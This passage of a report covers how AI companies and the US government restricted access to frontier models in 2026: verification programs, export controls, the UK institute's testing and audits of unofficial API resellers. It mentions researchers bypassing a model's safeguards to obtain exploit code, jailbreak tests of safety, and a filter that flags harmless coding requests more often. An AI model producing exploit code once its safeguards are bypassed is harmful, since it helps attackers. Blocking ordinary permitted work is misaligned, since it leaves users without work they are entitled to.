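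In one complaint, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, posted on OpenAI's forum, an applicant passed the Persona check but still got a message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to find the cause or pass the case on. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly, which suggests that the applicant's documents were in order, though the two companies may have been checking for different things.

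OpenAI has also admitted a mistake that affected more people. It corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from an undisclosed number of individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologized and asked the users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. A researcher who had met every requirement could lose a tool in the middle of a project and have to buy a security key to get it back.

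### The biology programs

OpenAI has several access routes for biologists, but none accepts individual applicants. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an early version for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledged that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. The current routes differ in which models they cover and who can apply.

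| OpenAI program | Who may apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | General-purpose models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with a business agreement | An older biology model for analyzing data, reading literature and planning experiments |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organizations that pass a further review | The newest biology model, for frontier research |
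| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind without API access |

GPT-Rosalind is a family of models that OpenAI built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) dates its launch to April 16 and says eligible organizations worldwide could apply from September 11. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* restricts the academic plan to US universities and requires the head of the laboratory or a designated lead to apply. Laboratories outside the US would need a business agreement.

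The lack of API access also limits academic laboratories. A team could ask GPT-Rosalind about one protein in a chat window or work with it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but the team couldn't send the same question about 10,000 proteins through its own software unless OpenAI separately approved API access for the university.

The conditions for the general-purpose models resemble those for handling dangerous materials more than those for opening an online account. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company asks organizations to confirm that they have:

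- policies on misconduct and a channel for reporting it
- controls against insiders who might abuse their access, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program

They must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover the costs if they violate the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI as a result. A pharmaceutical company already has staff for this, but a professor with four students would probably have to borrow the university's policies, act as the insider-threat lead and persuade a lawyer to accept the financial risk.

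AI companies have a good reason to prefer organizations over individual applicants in biology. One person with a few answers might do enormous harm, and colleagues may notice something that an AI company can't see in a request. But this works only if colleagues actually supervise the work. A well-run community laboratory could have better oversight than a careless university, and individuals who apply to OpenAI have no way to offer another form of supervision.

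Anthropic took longer to offer biologists a way around the blocks on its newest models. In *Expanding support for scientists*, it offered laboratories shared plans and credits but still kept biologists and chemists on Opus-class models. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for approved life science professionals. Neither company gives participant numbers or refusal rates in its descriptions of these biology programs.

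### Whether the gates stop capable attackers

Identity verification stops an attacker who needs the strongest model and can't pass the check. Others can use a weaker model, steal or buy access, or get real credentials. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programs, and warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A state can assign the work to a real institute with a registration number, a biosafety officer and a plausible research purpose, all of which would be much harder for an amateur with a false name to produce.

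Evidence from cyberattacks suggests that many attackers don't need the gated models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency said AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

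The verified access programs clearly didn't prevent this increase, but they may have prevented something worse. If criminals had been using Mythos freely, the agency might have seen many attacks through previously unknown flaws. Instead, it described familiar methods. But most criminals may have preferred those methods because they still worked, and nobody can compare this autumn with one in which the companies had released everything.

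Stricter checks at Anthropic or OpenAI can push both criminals and rejected researchers toward open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines. This is an example of displacement, in which a barrier moves an activity elsewhere without stopping it. The companies can then no longer see what the criminals are doing, and the researchers have to work with lower-quality models.

How much capability an attacker loses by moving to an open-weight model depends on how far those models lag behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Counting from April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a gap of that length would have closed between early October and early November. Epoch's figure is a general estimate and doesn't show that any open-weight model can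 now do what Mythos Preview did, but it suggests that restricting access to any particular level of hacking skill is useful for months rather than years.

### What defenders can do with a delay

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect the gap to close but argue that a temporary lead is still valuable. OpenAI calls it a "defender's window", a period in which defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The argument depends on defenders repairing flaws faster than attackers gain the ability to find them, so it can hold even if some attackers get past verification.

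Organizations had patched 75 of the 530 flaws in a May report on Glasswing, or about 14%, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: its 90-day disclosure period had not ended, some organizations had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair software already had too much work. But one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*.

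The value of the delay depends heavily on that speed. If defenders repair a share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open after *m* months is

(1 − *r*)^*m*.

Suppose defenders have six months to repair 1,000 flaws. If they repair 5% of the remaining flaws each month, about 735 are still open at the end. At 15%, the total is about 377, and at 30%, about 118. An attacker may need only one of them. A published patch can also show attackers where a flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it.

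Both companies have therefore started to pay for repairs and help small organizations. OpenAI committed $1 billion in September, mostly in subsidized access, and gave priority to groups such as water utilities, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It also offers free, regular scans to open-source projects that ask for them, according to Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026). Maintainers get a list of suspected flaws with suggested repairs, though Anthropic warns that the reports may contain errors. The scans give them some of the benefit of a restricted model without access to it.

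Defenders can't use the delay while they wait for approval, so the argument for a delay is also an argument for fast reviews. The small testing firm's three-week wait would take up about a tenth of a six-to-seven-month lead. If the firm first had to wait four months for its registration to reach one year, it would miss more than half. The independent researcher would never get Red Team Access, and any flaws they might have found with it would remain for somebody else to find.

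A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine or treatment usually takes years to develop, test and distribute, so a six-month delay would give biologists little time to prepare a defense. Verification for security work loses most of its purpose once attackers can download an equally capable model, and companies could then relax it. For biology, they may want to keep it as long as it makes dangerous knowledge even slightly harder to get, so virologists who fail the check have less reason to expect that waiting will help.

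## Access decided by the US government

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use some frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had made themselves until then. It barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic then withdrew both models for everyone. OpenAI released its next model only to a small group the government knew about. In September the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the UK's official testers until US agencies had examined them.

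### From the June order to the July releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched off both models for all customers.

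| Model | First release | Restriction | Return or wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, to the public | Offline for all customers from June 12 | July 1, to the public worldwide |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, to some Glasswing partners | Offline for all customers from June 12 | June 26, to a set of US organizations; never to the general public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, to about 20 customers | Limited at the government's request | July 9, to the public |

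Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but the letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, Anthropic could let its foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one to let them use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

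Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The model returned first on Anthropic's services, so laboratories that bought Claude through a cloud provider had to wait longer.

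### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

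David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. According to Sacks, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and the administration then imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

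Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. Every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

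Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the order on its own risk evaluation. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). On this bypass, the public evidence favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. Officials may have worried more about the next bypass, because a broad one could give any Fable 5 user the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

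Outside opinion of the order was mostly critical, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration and found it absurd that officials who favored selling advanced AI chips to China would bar Britain from the best US models. It also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for a rule that covered every foreign person in every country.

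### The legal basis

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Commerce Department can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a license for a particular kind of transaction. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

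The order covered people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national there is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply when the recipient is a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving technology. The user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department concluded that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which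 would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

Commerce could answer that access amounts to a transfer because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to *Harvard Law Review*, this argument would probably fail, because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though people can, with difficulty, work backward from them to the source code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the government's authority plausible. The model's weights most clearly count as controlled technology, and some of its answers might also qualify if they contained information needed to build or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix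 the safeguards. The government's legal argument is therefore stronger for restricting employees Anthropic has already vetted than for restricting anonymous customers abroad.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the legal question.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

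In its first announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance", but did not mention any difficulty in telling users' nationality. On June 30 it explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

This is believable for the first night. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Checking even 100 million of them in 90 minutes would have required more than 18,000 checks per second.

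Anthropic's photo-ID checks would not have solved the problem, because they covered only selected users and accepted driver's licenses, most of which don't show citizenship. A passport shows citizenship, but a US permanent resident with an Indian passport still counts as a US person. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* also considered the checks unlikely to bring the model back.

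API customers were also a problem, because Anthropic often can't see who is using their software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company could break the rule if its tools automatically sent a foreign employee's request to Fable 5. Before restoring a university's access, Anthropic would have needed the university to sort its staff and students by nationality.

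The explanation is less complete for the remaining two and a half weeks. Anthropic could have kept the models offline while it built a citizenship check, then readmitted Americans as they passed. It may have decided this was not worth the effort, since it called the order a misunderstanding and hoped to reverse it quickly. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. American customers who lose a product have a reason to complain to their government. No public evidence shows that this was Anthropic's motive.

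### What a nationality test excludes

Under a nationality test, it makes no difference whether a company knows and trusts somebody. The table applies a photo-ID check and the June order to five imaginary people, all with valid documents.

| Person | Passes a photo-ID check? | License needed under the June 12 order? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic safety researcher on a US work visa | Yes | Yes |
| British government tester in London | Yes | Yes |
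| Indian citizen with permanent US residence, working in Boston | Yes | No |
| American postdoctoral researcher working in Berlin | Yes | Yes, because the order covered every destination abroad |
| American in Ohio who secretly plans to attack a hospital's computers | Yes | No |

The safety researcher needs a license even though they have passed a job interview and Anthropic can monitor what they do at work. The would-be attacker in Ohio doesn't need one, despite having passed no such screening. The order would also have divided research groups. A professor with ten doctoral students, four of them on student visas, would have had to keep those four off the laboratory's account, however long they had worked there.

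A nationality test may still make sense if the threat is a foreign government, which can pressure its citizens or their relatives who still live in the country. That argument is stronger for a few rival states than for the whole world. It also assumes that a foreign intelligence service would use accounts in its own citizens' names, but the service could instead use an account stolen from an American, as some resellers do.

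The government's June 26 letter replaced the nationality test with a list of trusted organizations, whose foreign employees could use Mythos 5 on the same terms as their American colleagues. Students and researchers at unlisted universities gained no access, whether they were foreign or American.

### Effects on foreign researchers

There appears to be no public record of a foreign student, university employee or research partner losing work because of the nationality rule. The shutdown probably explains much of this, because foreign and American customers lost access to both models at the same time. Nationality could have made a practical difference only inside Anthropic, and the company has not described how its foreign staff worked during those weeks.

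Some evidence suggests that the order had broader effects. The researchers who objected to it said it was hampering legitimate defensive work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had set back allied countries' cyber defenses. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at US laboratories would go home, but this was a guess made within hours of the order.

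Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which foreign employees could access the models, directly or through other software. A university that followed the same advice would have had to list its foreign students and block their access before it could safely let anyone else use Fable 5. The controls ended before any university had to do this for a restored model.

### Government-approved customers at OpenAI

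The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small number of partners because of its advanced capabilities. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed, and about 20 customers got access on June 26.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were participating. O'Brien and CNN say the government approved the customers, which implies that officials could have refused one.

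OpenAI said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the fastest way to a broad release. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff much the same in a memo, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI didn't name the customers, so outsiders can't tell whether any were universities. It said its outside testers would continue red teaming during the preview. Independent testers without such an arrangement had to wait until July 9, when the model became available to the public, according to Quartz (2026).

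No published order required OpenAI to do any of this. A June 2 executive order had promised a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and had ruled out turning it into a licensing system. But OpenAI executives pointed out in a briefing that the process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI had also seen Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

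Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing who got the newest models with no law, process or oversight. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could resume. Researchers planning experiments that summer would have most needed an answer to the last question.

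The government's role continued after the models returned. CNBC reported on July 17 that the companies needed government approval for new partners in Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official replied that cooperation was voluntary and that companies alone decided the timing and scope of their releases (Quartz, 2026). CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but the list of organizations attached to Lutnick's June 26 letter shows that officials had approved individual customers at least once. The government also still helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

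In August, officials met technology companies to settle a review process for new models. It would cover only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Researchers and attackers who use open-weight models would therefore avoid any delay the reviews cause.

### The UK AI Security Institute

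The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. Leading companies have let it test their models before release, though no law requires them to. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

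Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to a set of US organizations. The company said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad. On September 22, two days before the request became public, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the dispute the institute's second blow that month.

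The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the US went first "because they're American companies", and that going first was its policy for every new frontier model. The security argument has some force, for the same reason as OpenAI's case for a defender's window. But the British testers look for weaknesses in the models' own safeguards, and finding those later also leaves US users less protected.

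The order of testing matters because a company can fix a problem more easily before it releases a model. If US agencies took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and the company released the model the next day, the institute would have no time to test it before release. After a public release, the institute's staff could use the same version as any other customer, but that would not help with Mythos 5.1, which the public couldn't use.

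The White House then reversed its decision. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that US developers could again give the institute early access without angering the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI.

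That October report is the latest public account of the institute's position. It describes companies as permitted to share their models, but mentions no obligation to do so and no promise that the US government won't make the same request again. Passport or background checks could not have restored the institute's access in September, because the White House had not questioned who its staff were or whether they could be trusted.

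## Researchers in countries without official access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't officially offer their APIs in China, Russia or Iran, and researchers there can't change that by showing a passport or passing a background check. Some buy access from unofficial resellers, and the public code for 187 research papers uses services of this kind.

### Where the companies offer their models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of supported regions, the countries and territories where they officially offer their models. The table compares OpenAI's and Google's June 2026 API lists with the April version of Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*.

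| Country or territory | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Yes | Added by May 2026 | Yes |

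Anthropic may have added other countries since April. In November, *美國公司禁止俄中等國公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, still listed Afghanistan, Myanmar, Venezuela and Yemen among the countries without official access.

The lists don't include reasons for a country's absence. All three companies are subject to US law, and Google offers its API in Venezuela, while OpenAI offers its own in Afghanistan and Myanmar. US law therefore probably doesn't forbid such sales, and the other companies may have stayed away because of security, demand or cost. Developers in countries missing from Google's list may still be able to get access through Vertex AI, the Google cloud service that the company suggests they try.

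### Anthropic's ownership rule

If access depended only on location, a Chinese company could open an office in Singapore and buy access there. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred organizations subject to control from an unsupported region from using Claude, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The rule covers any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. It could also cover organizations in which those companies hold smaller stakes, because majority ownership is only one form of control. If a Chinese company owned 40% of a German research institute and appointed its director, the institute couldn't be sure from the announcement whether the rule applied to it.

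Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) points out that Anthropic already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The new rule extended the ban to companies based elsewhere whose owners are in those countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but the earlier ban had already done so.

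Anthropic mainly argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want or where those employees work. A subsidiary abroad could use Claude to build tools for the military, or to train a rival model through distillation. Anthropic also objects to such companies competing with US technology firms, which is a commercial concern as well as a strategic one.

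The argument about compulsion also applies to Chinese universities. An identity check wouldn't address it, because the state can give an honest professor the same order as a dishonest one. The argument is much weaker when a linguist wants 500 sentences translated, since the state would gain almost nothing from the results, but Anthropic's announcement makes no exception for academic work. The argument also has little to do with Mali or the Central African Republic, and Anthropic's decision to open Claude to Ethiopia suggests that some countries lacked access for more ordinary reasons.

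New terms took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Sputnik, they bar every organization registered or headquartered outside the supported regions, and all its staff, wherever they are. Under this reading, a professor employed by a Beijing university who is spending a year in Boston would lose access. A Chinese citizen working for a German university would keep it, because the rule depends on employer and location. The US government's June order would have excluded both.

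Some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. The closed accounts may have belonged to people living in China, so these reports don't show that the passport was the reason. A month earlier, Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* described users in Russia and Hong Kong losing access.

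Large companies seem to have coped better than individual researchers such as doctoral students in Hong Kong, who have no foreign subsidiary through which to get access. According to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026), Anthropic stepped up its detection after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance were still using Claude ten months into the ownership rule.

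### Exclusion, payment and price

A company's rules may exclude a researcher, the researcher may lack a usable ID or payment card, or the model may cost too much. These problems need different solutions, though people often treat them as one.

Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per scientific project and says any researcher may apply. But the program's official rules, updated in August 2026, exclude legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and three occupied areas of Ukraine. Yemen isn't on that list, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, so the credits would be of little use to a scientist living in the country.

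Other researchers live in supported countries but still can't sign up. A company may check their phone number and card as well as their photo ID. In late 2025, Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* required physical presence in a supported location and a phone number from one. If a card fails, Anthropic also tells the customer to check that the billing address and the card's country of origin are supported. OpenAI blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. A Russian chemist working in Germany could therefore lose an OpenAI account by paying with a card from a Russian bank.

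Even a card from a supported country may not work. Plu's *Paying for Claude (Anthropic) from Ethiopia* says Ethiopian cards often fail when a subscription renews. Plu sells a replacement card, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

Price is a barrier for some researchers. In late 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An experiment with 10 million of each cost $112.50, a minor expense for a Boston laboratory but a large one for a student in a poor country. OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing* describes local pricing for ChatGPT subscriptions but not for the API. Subsidies can solve this problem, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program Application* especially invites researchers with limited money and institutional support, but only from countries where its API is available.

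### How the audit found 17 resellers

Researchers at CISPA, a German information security center, published *Real Money, Fake Models* in March 2026. They wanted to know how often scientists use unofficial resellers and whether the resellers deliver what they advertise.

The researchers started with papers accepted in 2024 by two leading conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for language processing. Of these papers, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects called a language model through an API. Of those 92, 21 (23%) used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, found new resellers in those projects, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared.

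The researchers counted a service only if it sold access through its own credentials and didn't disclose where its answers came from. They left out Microsoft's Azure and other documented sellers. They found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

The figure of 21 out of 92 is the better guide to how common the practice is because it is a share of a defined group, though it covers only authors at two conferences who published their code. The count of 187 papers can't be converted into a share, and the true number is probably higher because the search couldn't detect authors who kept their code private. However, a reseller's address in a project's code doesn't prove that the published results came from that reseller. The authors might have used it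 for early tests and then switched to an official API.

Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing, so nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

### What three resellers delivered

The researchers tested three of the services, which they called A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They chose services that were popular and open to the public, and that sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They bought access to eight models from each, for 24 combinations of reseller and model, and sent the same questions to the resellers and the official APIs. They ran every test three times.

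| Model | Test | Reseller | Accuracy compared with the official API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Medical licensing questions | A, E and H | 47 points lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Legal reasoning | A, E and H | 40 to 43 points lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition mathematics | A | 40 points lower |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Competition mathematics | A | 39 points lower |
| GPT-5-mini | Graduate-level science | E | 1 point higher |

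Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the medical questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers, which is among the worst results. On mathematics and science, average accuracy across all eight models fell by 2.6 points at reseller E, 6.5 at H and 9.8 at A, so a researcher using E for such work might not have noticed the drop.

The safety tests measured how harmful a model's answers were after a jailbreak, an attempt to make the model ignore its safeguards. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness when accessed officially, but only 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through reseller A and 0.02 officially, but both scores are so low that the difference means little.

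### What the identity test can show

The researchers used a fingerprinting method called LLMmap to find out which model was answering. It sends a set of chosen questions, compares the answers with those of known models, and reports the closest match. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official version.

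The researchers tested the method on six of their own services, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged a genuine model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. If all 24 of the resellers' models had been genuine, the method would have been expected to flag fewer than one, so chance can't explain the 11 it flagged. A separate statistical test found differences from the official answers in 40 of 66 comparisons.

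A failed fingerprint test doesn't prove which model was running or that the seller meant to deceive anyone. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised. The GPT-5 sold by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but it scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done much worse, so the substitute may have been a different model.

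Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, although its medical accuracy had fallen sharply at each. The researchers suggest that the resellers sold the real model but cut how much it reasoned before answering, which would save money. If so, the audit's two best-known figures reflect different problems, and the 37% figure isn't evidence of a fake model.

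These figures can't be generalized to the 14 untested services. The researchers didn't choose A, E and H at random, and results varied widely even among these three, with five of the eight models failing the identity test at A, four at H and two at E. A reseller can also change its supplier from one week to the next.

### A second study, with newer models

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Relays are third-party services that pass a customer's requests on to a model. The researchers wrote questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, then compared each relay's accuracy with the official API's.

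Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed from the official model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link is only suggestive. The CISPA audit found no link between price and accuracy, though it had only 24 cases. Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly through the worst relay, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

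When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of relay and model had changed status. One relay that charged the official price passed the tests for GPT-6 Astra in the first round and failed them in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize hadn't been awarded yet, so part of its traffic may have gone to an older model. A scientist who checked a service only once, at the start of a project, could easily miss such a change.

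Five of the relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. At the one relay where Wu and colleagues could check this against the account balance, the customer paid for the extra tokens, which reduces the savings from a low price per token.

This sample differs from the services that Chinese scientists are likely to use. All 20 relays had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal, and the researchers tested them from the United States. Passing the test was also weak evidence against partial substitution. In simulations where a quarter of Astra's answers came from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the method detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

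### Effects on published research

Suppose a team in Shanghai uses an unofficial service to test what it believes is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports that the model answers 37% of medical questions correctly. A team in London repeats the experiment through Google and gets 84%. Both teams have reported honestly, but the Shanghai result describes the unofficial service, which may no longer exist. Reviewers can't detect this from the paper, because it names the model as Gemini.

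Errors in safety research can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A team that measured 0.67 through a reseller would make Gemini look more resistant to the attack than it is, and people who relied on the paper might deploy the model with too little protection. If a reseller secretly used a model with weaker safeguards, the team might announce a successful attack that the developer couldn't reproduce. Researchers in restricted countries would then find it harder to get real flaws taken seriously.

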